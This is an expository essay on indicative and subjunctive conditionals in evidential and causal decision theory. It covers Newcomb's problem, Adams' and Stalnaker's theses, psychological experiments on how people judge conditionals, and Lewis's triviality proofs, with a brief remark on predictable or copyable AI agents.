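# Indicative and subjunctive conditionals in the choices of agents that can be predicted or copied

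## Two kinds of "if" and two rules for choosing

A conditional is a sentence that joins two clauses with "if". English has two main kinds. Indicative conditionals, such as "if the train is late, we will miss the film", are about what is true if the first clause turns out to be true. Subjunctive conditionals, such as "if the train were late, we would miss the film", are about what would happen if the first clause were true, and the speaker often believes it is false. Philosophers also call these counterfactuals.

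Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses among possible acts, has two leading rules. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent weights each outcome by its probability given the act. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent weights each outcome by the probability that the act would lead to it. The two rules often select the same act, but they can select different acts when someone has predicted the agent's choice or when a copy of the agent faces the same choice. A common explanation of this difference is that EDT uses the indicative "if" and CDT uses the subjunctive "if". Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued over whether that pairing is right and whether conditionals of either kind can support a rule for choosing.

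### Credence and expected utility

Both rules start from credences. A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true), and P(S) stands for the agent's credence in the proposition S. Credences also come in a conditional form. P(S|A), "the probability of S given A", is the share of A's probability that falls where S is true as well:

P(S|A) = P(A and S) / P(A)

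Suppose a student has credence 0.5 that she will study tonight, and 0.45 that she will both study tonight and pass tomorrow's exam. Then P(pass|study) is 0.45 / 0.5, or 0.9. The formula is undefined when P(A) is 0, because it would require dividing by zero. This is a technicality for most purposes, but it causes trouble for an agent who is already certain what it will do.

Expected utility is a weighted average. The agent assigns a value to each possible outcome of an act, multiplies each value by a probability and adds up the results. *Day 1* (Fusco and Mandelkern 2024), the opening notes of a summer-school course on conditionals and decision, gives the example of someone who can insure a €100 bike for €40. Without insurance, the owner has €100 if the bike isn't stolen and nothing if it is. With insurance, the owner has €60 either way. Buying insurance is therefore better if the probability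 of theft is above 0.4.

That sum assumes that theft is equally likely whatever the owner does, but the probability of an outcome often depends on the act. In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco describes a student who can either study or party on the night before a test. Passing is worth 100 to her and the party is worth 10. Whether she is going to pass or fail, she is better off by 10 for having partied. Decision theorists say that one act dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world, so here partying dominates studying. This is still a terrible argument for partying, because studying makes her more likely to pass.

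The repair is to use the probability of each state given the act. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the classic source for the resulting formula, in which D(A and S) is the desirability of doing A when S is the case:

V(A) = the sum, over all states S, of P(S|A) × D(A and S)

If P(pass|study) is 0.9 and P(pass|party) is 0.4, then V(study) is 0.9 × 100 = 90 and V(party) is 0.4 × 110 + 0.6 × 10 = 50. She should study. EDT is the rule of choosing the act with the highest V.

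Conditional probability measures evidence, however, and one thing can be evidence of another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. A first toss that lands heads is a reason to expect heads on the second, though the first toss does not affect the second. In Fusco's example, people who see a therapist are more likely than others to suffer from anxiety, so seeing one is evidence of being anxious. That is no reason to stay away, because the visit does not cause the anxiety. Cases like this motivate CDT, whose followers choose the act with the highest U, a kind of expected utility that counts an outcome in an act's favour only to the extent that the act would bring it about.

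### The Oswald sentences

"Would bring it about" is already subjunctive wording. A standard pair of sentences shows how much can hang on that:

- If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have.

Both sentences join the same two ideas. Anyone who knows that somebody shot Kennedy should be sure of the indicative, whatever they think about Oswald. The subjunctive is a much bolder claim, because it is true only if a second gunman was waiting or something else made the killing inevitable. A person who thinks Oswald acted alone should reject it.

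Fusco and Mandelkern (2024), in *Days 2-3*, trace the difference to two probabilities. Given everything we now know, the probability that someone shot Kennedy, conditional on Oswald not having done it, is about 1. Before the shooting, the chance that someone would shoot Kennedy if Oswald did not was low. They match the indicative to the first probability and the subjunctive to the second.

The example goes back to the philosopher Ernest Adams in 1970, though later authors have changed the wording. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Adams called one conditional of his pair justified and the other unjustified, rather than true and false, because he denied that conditionals are true or false. So the safe conclusion is that two conditionals with the same parts but different kinds of "if" can deserve very different degrees of belief.

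The grammatical line between the two kinds is rough. A subjunctive conditional need not be contrary to fact. A doctor who says "if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly these symptoms" may be arguing that Jones did take arsenic (*Counterfactuals*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019). The verb is also not always in the subjunctive mood. *Prolegomena to a theory of X-marking* (von Fintel and Iatridou, 2020) therefore proposes replacing both labels with "X-marking", since the same verb forms also appear in wishes and in some claims about what one ought to do.

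Conditionals about the future are the awkward cases for decision theory. Suppose someone warns, "If you go in, you will get hurt." The listener stays outside, the roof collapses, and the speaker says, "You see, if you had gone in, you would have got hurt." The second remark seems to repeat the first from a later point in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives this example and records a long dispute over how to classify such "will" sentences. Some theorists, including Allan Gibbard, group them with "would" sentences rather than with other indicatives. Frank Jackson defends the traditional grouping, and Jonathan Bennett has held both views. An agent deciding what to do thinks almost entirely in conditionals about the future, so the conditionals most relevant to choice are also the hardest to classify. The contrast in the Oswald pair, which is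 about the past, may not carry over to them.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the case that divides EDT from CDT most sharply. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick (1969) first discussed it in print in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

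| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) states conditions that most discussions leave unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Once it has filled the boxes, nobody can change their contents. The agent starts deliberating only after that, and can take as long as it likes. It cares only about the money from this one episode, so it has no reason to build a reputation for later rounds.

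Neal is also careful about what "reliable" means. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. That figure alone settles very little: if 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a lazy predictor who always forecasts two boxes is right 99% of the time, and every one-boxer goes home with nothing. The problem needs a predictor who is right about 99% of the people who take one box and also about 99% of the people who take both. With credences to match, the calculation of V runs:

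V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows EDT takes one box. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher V whenever the predictor's reliability is above 50.05%, which is barely better than a coin toss.

The argument for taking both boxes does not depend on probabilities. The million is already either in the opaque box or not. If it is, taking both boxes gets $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box gets $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both gets $1,000 and taking only the opaque box gets nothing. Taking both gets $1,000 more in either case, so two-boxing dominates. The blog essay *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* adds a friend who can look into the opaque box but may not report what is inside. Whatever the friend sees, she will want the agent to take both, so the agent hardly needs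 to hear her advice.

The same pattern of argument failed for the student, so a two-boxer has to explain why it works here. A causal theorist answers that studying affects whether the student passes, while taking a box does not affect a prediction that has already been made. An evidentialist replies that dominance arguments require states that are evidentially independent of the acts, and that the prediction fails this test just as the exam result does. Both sides accept dominance reasoning when states are independent of acts, but they disagree about what counts as independence.

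Robert Stalnaker gave the causal answer in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, written just after he came across Nozick's article and later published as *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker, 1980). He wrote that an act can be evidence for a good state without contributing to it, and that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to perform the act. He proposed weighting outcomes by the probabilities of conditionals instead of conditional probabilities. Gibbard and Harper (1981) developed this proposal into a full theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, and called the resulting quantity U.

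Many philosophers are not persuaded by the ostrich objection. Nozick observed that almost everyone finds the right answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over which answer it is. Philosophers are still split. *Newcomb's problem*, a reference article, reports that 39.0% of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

### Lewis's diagnosis

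Why do intelligent people who agree on every fact of the case find opposite answers obvious? David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), offered an explanation in a few lines. One-boxers, he wrote, "are convinced by indicative conditionals". They reason that the million is theirs if they leave the thousand alone, and that it isn't if they take both boxes. Two-boxers, of whom Lewis was one, are convinced by counterfactuals. If he took only the one box, he would end up a thousand dollars poorer than he is going to be after taking both. Lewis attached a conception of rationality to each camp. One-boxers prize V-rationality, which is maximizing V, a quantity that makes no mention of causes. Two-boxers prize U-rationality, which is maximizing U. (The paper's title is the one-boxers' taunt, and most of its four pages concern whether a predictor can reward irrationality.)

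The sentences on Lewis's two lists do not contradict each other. A two-boxer can accept the one-boxer's indicatives, allowing for the predictor's 1% of errors. Stalnaker did so in his letter, saying that after taking both boxes it is rational to bet that the million is not there, and that after taking one box it would have been rational to bet that it is. A one-boxer can admit that the contents of the box are fixed and that both boxes together hold a thousand more than that box alone. On Lewis's picture, the two disagree about which conditionals an agent should act on, and need not disagree about the conditionals themselves.

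Lewis added in brackets that only "normal" counterfactuals persuade two-boxers, not backtracking ones, which let the past differ to fit the supposed act. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives an everyday example of backtracking. If a man is obsessive about his eight hours of sleep, it is natural to say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. The same reading is available to someone facing the boxes. "If I were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and I would be rich" is a subjunctive conditional in good English, and it supports one-boxing. The article doubts that English rules out such readings, but allows that a causal decision theorist can stipulate the reading the theory needs. That is fair, but it means that the word "would" is not enough to pick out the conditionals that support two-boxing.

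### The correspondence claim

Lewis remarked on which sentences persuade whom, and others have turned this into a thesis about the rules themselves. This thesis, the correspondence claim, is that EDT is reasoning with indicative conditionals and CDT is reasoning with subjunctive ones. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* comes close to this wording. Its evidentialist describes the state of the world with the indicative "if I perform A, I'll get x", written A → x, and takes its probability to be P(x|A). Its causalist uses the subjunctive "if I performed A, I would get x", written A □→ x. The correspondence claim is a tidy way to teach the subject, but it merges three questions that need separate answers.

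1. Does the grammar match the rules?
2. Do the probabilities of the conditionals supply the numbers that the rules need?
3. Does the match survive when the agent is predictable?

The grammatical evidence is mixed. Gibbard and Harper state their causal theory in terms of what would happen if the agent were to act. Stalnaker's letter switches moods within a single sentence, comparing "what will happen" if he does one thing with "what would happen" if he did another. Cantwell (2013), in *Conditionals in causal decision theory*, argues that a suitable account of indicatives makes them a good basis for CDT, the reverse of the standard pairing. Backtracking subjunctives, meanwhile, favour one-boxing, so there is some case for pairing each kind of conditional with either rule.

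The problem with the numbers is less obvious. Calculating V requires P(S|A), which is one probability divided by another. EDT reasons with indicatives in an exact sense only if this ratio is also the probability of a single sentence, "if A, S". As Fusco and Mandelkern point out in their first day's notes, the vertical bar in P(S|A) is not a connective that builds a sentence out of A and S. Whether some sentence has that probability is therefore a substantive question in logic.

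CDT has its own version of the difficulty. If a coin is never flipped, the sentence "if I flipped this coin, it would land heads" may be neither true nor false, or it may be false along with the matching sentence about tails. Either way, the probabilities of the two sentences may not add up to 1, in which case they can't be used as weights in an average. The problem is worse on the many theories that treat "if A, S" as a claim about every relevant possibility in which A holds. Fusco and Mandelkern note that on these theories, even "if I were to take both boxes, I would get more money" has probability zero.

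Predictability makes both rules harder to apply. An agent that can predict its own choice may become certain that it will take both boxes. Its credence in taking one box is then 0, so P(million|one box), which the indicative rule uses, is undefined. The subjunctive rule has a different problem. If the laws of nature and the state of the world last week determine what the agent does, then the past or the laws would have to be different for the agent to act differently, and it is not obvious what "holding the prediction fixed" means.

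These pressures are fairly mild for human choosers. Neal restricts the standard problem to human participants, and argues that nearly perfect prediction of a person could come only from simulating that person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. The pressures are stronger for artificial agents, because anyone who has a program can read its code, run it in advance on the same input, or start a second copy. If the program is deterministic, an earlier run perfectly predicts a later one on the same input.

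Researchers already put questions of this sort to language models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) studies cooperation between models that receive signals of how similar they are. It draws on a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems and measures similarity by how often two agents give the same answer. In one question, two exact copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. "If I cooperate, my copy will cooperate" is then close to certain. "If I cooperated, my copy would cooperate" is harder to assess because neither copy's move causes the other's, but both moves come from the same code.

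## Adams' thesis: indicative conditionals and conditional probability

EDT weights each outcome by P(S|A), so the indicative half of the correspondence claim needs a link between that conditional probability and the sentence "if A, S". The usual link goes back to a 1929 remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. He imagined two people arguing about whether q will happen if p does, when neither knows whether p is true. He wrote that they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis, and that they are thereby "fixing their degrees of belief in q given p".

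### From the Ramsey test to a number

Later philosophers turned the remark into a procedure, the Ramsey test. To find out how strongly to believe "if A, S", you suppose that A is true, change your other beliefs only as far as consistency requires, and see how strongly you then believe S. *What is required for the truth of a general conditional?* (Wang, Over and Liang, 2022) applies the test to a box of soybeans that are too old to germinate. To judge the probability of "if a bean from the box gets enough water, it will sprout within a week", we suppose that a bean gets enough water, infer that it will not sprout, and give the conditional a probability of 0.

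P(S|A) is meant to measure the degree of belief in S on the supposition of A, so the Ramsey test leads straight to the claim that one's degree of belief in "if A, S" should be P(S|A). Sikorski (2022), in *Rethinking the Acceptability and Probability of Indicative Conditionals*, objects that this is hardly an argument, because the claim just restates the test with numbers, and anyone who doubts one will doubt the other. That seems right. Simple cases in which P(S|A) is plainly the correct degree of belief support the claim better.

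Someone rolls a fair die and keeps it covered. How probable is it that if it landed on an even number, it landed on six? The natural answer is 1/3, because one of the three even numbers is six. This is also P(six|even), which is 1/6 divided by 1/2.

Introductory logic courses instead treat "if A, S" as the material conditional, which means "not A, or S". "If even, six" would then mean "not even, or six", which is true if the die landed on one, three, five or six, so its probability would be 2/3, twice what it should be. "If even, not six" would mean "not even, or not six", which has a probability of 5/6. The probabilities of the two conditionals would add up to 1.5.

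The probability of the material conditional exceeds P(S|A) by P(not A) × P(not S|A), so the error tends to be largest when A is unlikely. Singmann, Klauer and Over (2014), in *New normative standards of conditional reasoning and the dual-source model*, give the example "If we spin the coin 100 times then we will get 100 heads." Read as a material conditional, this becomes more probable the less likely we are to spin the coin.

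The same fault makes the material reading unsuitable for decisions. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem is 99% sure that it will take both boxes, and believes the predictor is right about 99% of people who take one. On the material reading, "if I take one box, I will get the million" has a probability of 0.9999, and "if I take one box, I will get nothing" has a probability of 0.9901. The conditional probabilities, 0.99 and 0.01, can serve as weights in an average of the two outcomes, but the material ones can't because they add up to more than 1.

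### Assertability, truth and learning

Ernest Adams' thesis, as Lewis (1986) explains it in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, is that the assertability of an indicative "If A, then S" goes by P(S|A), much as the assertability of other sentences goes by their probability of being true. Assertability is how fit a sentence is for a speaker to assert. The thesis covers only simple conditionals, with no further "if" inside either clause.

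Stalnaker's thesis is stronger. Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, treated a conditional as a proposition in its own right and required that its probability equal the conditional probability:

P(A → S) = P(S|A)

In his example, the probability of "if Nixon is nominated then Johnson will win" should be the probability that Johnson will win on the condition that Nixon is nominated. Philosophers often call this claim "the Equation", but they use names for it loosely. *Triviality and Tenability*, by Boylan and Mandelkern, lists "Adams' thesis", "Stalnaker's thesis" and "the Equation" as labels for the same claim. Stalnaker later withdrew his support for it, as Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz (2024) mention.

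Lewis rejected Stalnaker's thesis but regarded Adams' as well established, and by 1986 he favoured the explanation of it in Jackson (1979), *On Assertion and Indicative Conditionals*. On Jackson's account, an indicative is true under the same conditions as the material conditional, but its assertability follows P(S|A). "If the die landed even, it landed on six" would be true with probability 2/3 but assertable only to degree 1/3. EDT uses the conditional probability, 1/3, which on this account is not the probability that the sentence is true.

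Both theses concern an agent's credences at a single time. They are separate from conditionalization, the standard rule for updating on evidence, under which an agent who learns only E should adopt its old P(S|E) as its new credence in S. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues for a different update when someone who learns that E is true also changes their view of how it is true. Supposing something also differs from finding it out. An office worker may be confident that if there is a spy in the office, nobody suspects it. If she found out that there was a spy, she would suspect it herself, so she would stop believing that nobody did.

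### Building V from indicatives

Suppose that Stalnaker's thesis is true. We can then replace P(S|A) in the formula for V with the probability of an indicative conditional:

V(A) = the sum, over all states S, of P(A → S) × D(A and S)

For the agent facing Newcomb's boxes, P(one box → million) is 0.99 and P(one box → nothing) is 0.01, so V(one box) is $990,000 as before, but the calculation now has a different interpretation. If exactly one of the conditionals "if I do A, S" is true, there is a fact about how things will go if the agent does A, and V(A) is the agent's expectation of how well they will go. An evidentialist can ask "what will happen if I do this?", give each possible answer a probability, and average the values of the answers, weighted by those probabilities. This interpretation would make indicative conditionals the foundation of EDT.

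Stalnaker's 1970 conditional also covered cases in which the speaker knows that the antecedent is false, such as who would have won the 1964 election if Kennedy had lived. If the equation held for those conditionals too, his 1972 proposal to weight outcomes by the probabilities of these conditionals would have made no difference, and CDT would have been equivalent to EDT. The equation therefore has to hold for the conditionals that EDT uses but not for the ones that CDT uses.

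The derivation of V assumes that "if A, S" is a proposition, that it has an ordinary probability, and that the equation holds for every rational credence. Philosophers have challenged all three assumptions.

Adams denied that conditionals are true or false, and therefore that they are propositions. Sikorski thinks this denial has serious drawbacks. We use conditionals as premises in arguments, and an argument is usually considered valid if it preserves truth. We also put conditionals inside larger sentences, as when we say that a traveller must be in Rome if she went to Italy, or else in Bordeaux if she went to France. An evidentialist who agrees with Adams can still calculate V from P(S|A), but V is then no longer an expectation over facts about what will happen if the agent acts.

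Betting shows why the probability of a conditional may not be the probability that an ordinary proposition is true. Stalnaker justified the formula for P(S|A) with conditional bets, which are off unless a condition holds. Suppose someone bets €6 that a die shows six, on the condition that it shows an even number. They can get the same result from two plain bets at fair odds, €3 on "odd" and €3 on "six". If the die shows an odd number, they get their €6 back. If it shows six, they collect €18, and if it shows two or four, they lose the €6. A €6 bet that returns €18 is fair when the probability of winning is 1/3, which is what the formula gives for six on the condition of an even number. However, the conditional bet has three possible results (won, lost and off), whereas an ordinary proposition is either true or false.

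The mathematician Bruno de Finetti accepted the third result. On his account, "if A, S" is true when A and S are both true, false when A is true and S is false, and void when A is false. *On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* (2023) gives its probability as the probability that it is true, given that it is true or false. This makes the equation correct for simple conditionals. But these "probabilities" break the standard rules of probability, according to Schwarz in *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals*.

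Schwarz also points out a problem with sentences that join "if A, C" to "if not A, D". One of the antecedents must be false, so one half is always void, and on de Finetti's treatment of "and" the whole can never be true. An example is "If I take one box I will get a million, and if I don't I will get a thousand", which is the sort of thing a person choosing between boxes wants to believe. A different rule for "and" avoids this but gives the wrong probability to a conditional joined to a logical truth.

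The equation must also hold generally, because a foundation for EDT has to work for agents with different evidence and for an agent whose evidence changes. Boylan and Mandelkern therefore state the thesis for every probability function that gives A a positive probability. Lewis's triviality results, discussed in the next section, show that no conditional with a single fixed meaning can meet this requirement except in trivial cases.

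Agents who are still deliberating raise a separate problem for Adams' thesis. Mellor (1993), in *How to Believe a Conditional*, imagines Oswald considering "If Oswald doesn't kill Kennedy, someone else will" while he decides what to do. Oswald may have no credence about what he will do. P(S|A) is then undefined, because the ratio that defines it requires a credence in A. Yet Oswald can still accept the conditional to some degree, and that degree may settle what he does. Mellor concludes that Adams' thesis is false. He holds that accepting a conditional means being disposed to believe S if one comes to believe A.

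A defender can answer that P(S|A) is a basic attitude rather than a ratio, and that it shows in the odds someone would accept for a conditional bet. Mellor replies that this makes Adams' thesis vacuous. The indicative conditional would then be just another name for P(S|A). This may not matter much to an evidentialist, because calculating V requires P(S|A) but not an informative thesis about English.

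### Experiments on the equation

Psychologists have tested the equation as a description of how people use "if". In a common design, they tell participants how many cards of each kind a pack contains and ask how probable it is that if a card drawn at random is round, it is red. Oberauer and Wilhelm (2003), in *The Meaning(s) of "If"*, ran three experiments of this general type and found that most people took the conditional to express a high conditional probability, though a minority did not.

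*Understanding Conditionals in the East* reports results from an experiment that Politzer and colleagues published in 2010. More than 60% of participants gave the conditional probability both as the probability of an indicative conditional and as the probability of winning a bet on it. About 15% gave the probability that both clauses were true. There was no sign that anyone used the material conditional.

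Singmann and colleagues used everyday sentences instead of packs of cards. They asked 30 participants to judge four conditionals each, from a list of 16 that included "If Greece leaves the Euro then Italy will too." Participants rated the probability of the conditional, and later rated P(S|A), P(A and S) and P(not A, or S) in separate questions. Ratings of the conditional correlated at 0.84 with ratings of P(S|A), but only at 0.09 with ratings of the material conditional, "not A, or S". They also correlated at 0.61 with ratings of P(A and S), but these predicted nothing further once the analysis took P(S|A) into account.

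These results rule out the material conditional as an account of ordinary "if". They support the equation less firmly, because Singmann and colleagues chose believable conditionals with at least a weak causal link between the clauses. Sikorski makes a similar complaint about several of the earlier studies. *The relevance effect and conditionals* (Skovgaard-Olsen, Singmann and Klauer, 2016) varied the link, comparing cases where A makes S more probable, less probable, or neither. Ratings of the conditional followed P(S|A) closely when A made S more probable, but were well below it in the other cases. The equation did better for "even if" sentences, which do not suggest that A is a reason for S.

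If the equation is correct, "if A, S" should never seem less probable than "A and S", because P(S|A) can never be lower than P(A and S). Skovgaard-Olsen's *Relevance and Conditionals* reports a related experiment in which conformity to this rule fell from 87% when A supported S to 54% when A was irrelevant. When participants judged P(S|A) directly, conformity stayed at around 78%, so the word "if" seems to cause the drop.

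Adams' thesis, which is about assertability, has if anything done worse. Sikorski describes a 2010 experiment by Douven and Verbrugge that found only a weak correlation between a conditional's acceptability to people and its conditional probability. Krzyżanowska, Collins and Hahn (2017), in *Between a conditional's antecedent and its consequent*, asked 100 people to rate on a seven-point scale how natural sentences were to assert. Sentences like "If Sophie likes the Alps, then she will enjoy hiking in the Pyrenees" averaged 5.91. Sentences like "If Sophie likes the Alps, then mountaineering can be dangerous" averaged 2.44, although mountaineering can certainly be dangerous whatever Sophie likes. The average was 4.92 when two speakers said the clauses one after the other, without "if", so a shared topic is enough to make the clauses natural in a conversation, though apparently not in a conditional.

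Defenders of the equation reply that an irrelevant antecedent makes a conditional odd to say but no less likely to be true. The evidence is mixed. In one study that Skovgaard-Olsen describes, participants called conditionals true whenever both clauses were true, even when the first was evidence against the second. Later tests, which Sikorski reviews, did not find the usual signs of a merely conversational effect.

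Sikorski suggests restricting the equation to cases where A makes S more probable. This would fit the data, but V still could not be derived from the restricted equation. The probabilities of the possible states add up to 1 whether or not the agent does A, so an act that makes some states more probable must make others less probable. The restricted equation would therefore always omit some of the weights in V. In the bike insurance example it would omit all of them, since buying insurance doesn't change the probability of theft.

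### Hájek's doubts about Adams' thesis

Hájek (2012), in *The Fall of "Adams' Thesis"?*, argues that giving up truth and keeping assertability does not make the thesis safe. He finds it unclear what the thesis says, offers several precise versions, and rebuts a number of the arguments in its favour. One problem is the idea that assertability goes by probability even for sentences without "if". *Probability and Assertion* gives the example of a lottery player who knows that his ticket will almost certainly lose but refuses to say "My ticket won't win", because he bought it for the chance of winning.

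Hájek's new argument compares the number of values that probabilities and conditional probabilities can take. The probability that a fair die lands in a given set of faces is always a whole number of sixths, but P(six|at least three) is 1/4, which no set of faces has as its probability. Dividing the possibilities more finely can produce a set with probability 1/4, but it also creates new conditional probabilities that no set's probability matches. Hájek proved that this always happens when a probability function has finitely many values. If the assertability of conditionals always equalled P(S|A), assertability would therefore have to come in finer degrees than probability does. He finds this implausible and expects the reverse, since our sense of what is fit to say is surely coarser than our credences. A follower of Adams could accept the extra degrees, but would then have to explain what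 they measure.

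## Lewis's triviality results and what they mean for evidential decision theory

The derivation of V from indicatives needs Stalnaker's thesis to hold for every rational credence function. Lewis proved in 1976 (reprinted in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*) that this is impossible, except in trivial cases, if the conditional has a single fixed meaning. He regretted this, because the thesis would have explained why the assertability of indicatives follows P(S|A).

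### The 1976 proof

Let A and S be ordinary propositions with no "if" in them, and let P(A and S) and P(A and not S) both be above 0. Write Q for the credences of someone who starts with P and then learns S, so that Q(X) is P(X|S). Write R for the credences of someone who starts with P and learns that S is false. Fusco and Mandelkern (2024), in *Day 4*, spell out the proof more fully than Lewis did. In outline it runs:

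1. P(A → S) = P(A → S|S) × P(S) + P(A → S|not S) × P(not S). This is the law of total probability, which divides a proposition's probability between the cases where S is true and the cases where S is false. Using it here assumes that A → S is a proposition like any other.
2. P(A → S) = Q(A → S) × P(S) + R(A → S) × P(not S). Only the notation has changed.
3. P(A → S) = Q(S|A) × P(S) + R(S|A) × P(not S). This step applies Stalnaker's thesis to Q and R. It assumes that conditionalizing a rational credence function always produces another rational one (closure under conditionalization), that the thesis holds for all of them, and that A → S means the same thing throughout.
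4. P(A → S) = 1 × P(S) + 0 × P(not S) = P(S). Someone who is certain of S stays certain of it on the supposition that A, and someone who is certain that S is false gives it no probability on that supposition.
5. P(S|A) = P(S). By Stalnaker's thesis for P itself, the left-hand side of line 4 is P(S|A).

It follows that A is never evidence for or against S, which is absurd. Suppose a referee had a 0.5 chance of flipping a fair coin a minute ago. The probability that the coin landed heads is 0.25, and the probability that it landed heads if the referee flipped it is 0.5 (the numbers come from Fusco and Mandelkern). The proof would make these two probabilities equal.

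The coin example also shows how the assumptions conflict. The conditional "if the referee flipped the coin, it landed heads" should have probability 0.5. Cases where the coin landed heads contribute 0.25, so the other 0.25 has to come from cases where the referee never flipped it. The probability of the conditional given that there were no heads is therefore 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, and by conditionalization that should be the credence of someone who learns that there were no heads. But this person should be certain that if the referee flipped the coin, it did not land heads, and Stalnaker's thesis gives them a credence of 0 in the conditional.

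Lewis called a language trivial if it cannot describe three mutually exclusive possibilities. He proved that only trivial languages can contain a conditional whose probability equals the probability of its consequent given its antecedent under every probability function. Newcomb's problem has four mutually exclusive possibilities, since the agent may take one box or both and the million may or may not be there.

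Suppose the agent is undecided, with credence 0.5 in taking one box, and the predictor is 99% reliable as before. P(million) is then 0.5, while P(million|one box) is 0.99. A credence function that met Lewis's assumptions could not have this gap. The million would have the same probability, m, whatever the agent did, and V would be:

V(one box) = m × $1,000,000

V(both boxes) = m × $1,000,000 + $1,000

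EDT would recommend taking both boxes by exactly the $1,000 that causal theorists point to. One-boxing depends on a correlation between choice and prediction, and the thesis that would have given the one-boxer's conditionals their probabilities would rule that correlation out. (The proof requires a fallible predictor. If the agent is certain that nobody ever takes one box and finds it empty, P(A and not S) is 0 and the argument does not apply to this pair of propositions.)

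### Can a narrower thesis escape?

Stalnaker's thesis only has to hold for functions that could represent somebody's beliefs, not for every probability function. Lewis replied in 1976 that people change their beliefs by conditionalizing, so this smaller class is also closed under conditionalization and the proof still works.

Lewis later decided that this proof had a gap. A person's total evidence is normally quite specific, and the negation of something specific is vague. Nobody's total evidence is just "not S", so R may not represent anyone's beliefs. He therefore replaced S and not S with a list of all the specific bodies of evidence a person might have at a given time. The list is finite because people can only tell so many situations apart. The revised proof leads to the same conclusion.

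Another objection was that reasonable people do not become certain of their evidence, because anyone who did would bet at any odds that they had not misread it. Lewis thought this objection was fair for ordinary people, and turned to a more cautious rule from Richard Jeffrey, on which evidence raises the probability of S to something below 1 without changing credences conditional on S or on not S. He proved that this rule also trivializes the thesis.

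A simpler argument, which Fusco and Mandelkern take from Daniel Rothschild, leads to the same clash. Suppose someone learns only that either the referee flipped the coin or it landed heads if the referee flipped it. Every case in which the referee flipped the coin is still possible, so P(heads|flip) is still 0.5. But the cases in which there was no flip and the conditional is false, which had a probability of 0.25, are ruled out. By conditionalization, the conditional now has a probability of 0.5/0.75, or 2/3.

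### Proofs about a single credence function

All these arguments compare credences before and after learning, so someone who rejects closure can resist them. The counting argument that Hájek later used against Adams' thesis involves no learning. Suppose there are three possible worlds (complete ways things could be), each with a credence of 1/3. Every proposition then has a probability of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. But the probability that the first world is actual, given that either the first or the second is, is 1/2. No proposition has that probability, so the equation fails for this conditional whatever "if" means.

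A result that also covers probability functions with infinitely many values is traced by Fusco and Mandelkern to a 1974 letter from Stalnaker to Bas van Fraassen. It uses Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, on which "if A, B" is true just when B is true in one selected world where A is true. That world is the actual one if A is actually true, and otherwise the one that would be actual if A were true.

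In the referee's case, let C be the claim that the referee flipped the coin or it landed heads if the referee flipped it. C has a probability of 0.75. Consider the conditional "if C, then the referee did not flip heads". By Stalnaker's thesis its probability should be 0.5/0.75, or 2/3. We can also work it out by finding where it is true:

- When C is true, the conditional is true unless the referee flipped heads. This contributes 0.5.
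- When C is false, the referee did not flip the coin, and a flip would have come up tails. The selected world where C holds is either another world without a flip or the world with that tails flip. The conditional is true in both cases, which contributes the remaining 0.25.

The total is 0.75, not 2/3. So the thesis fails on Stalnaker's theory even for one person at one moment, without any assumption about how people learn.

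This counterexample has a conditional inside its antecedent. Van Fraassen proved in 1976 that for simpler antecedents, Stalnaker's logic and the equation are compatible. His construction represents each possibility as an endless sequence of worlds, drawn independently according to the person's credences. The first world in the sequence is how things are. "If A, B" is true when B is true in the first world of the sequence where A is true. For "if the referee flipped the coin, it landed heads", we add the probability that the first world has a flip that lands heads (1/4), the probability that the first has no flip and the second has heads (1/8), and so on:

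1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2

The same method gives the probability missing from Hájek's three worlds, since the series 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + ... also sums to 1/2. It avoids his argument by using infinitely many sequences of those worlds instead of the three worlds themselves.

Restricting the thesis to simple antecedents seems to lose little, since few people have firm views on the probability of "If this vase will break if dropped, it is made of glass." *Probabilities of Conditionals* (van Fraassen 2024) explains how one can also lift the restriction by weakening the logic, though Fusco and Mandelkern report that most philosophers find the weaker logic implausible. Neither move is enough to answer Lewis, whose 1976 proof contains only simple conditionals. The construction makes the equation true for one credence function at a time. If the person then learns something and conditionalizes, the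 old conditionals may no longer have the right probabilities.

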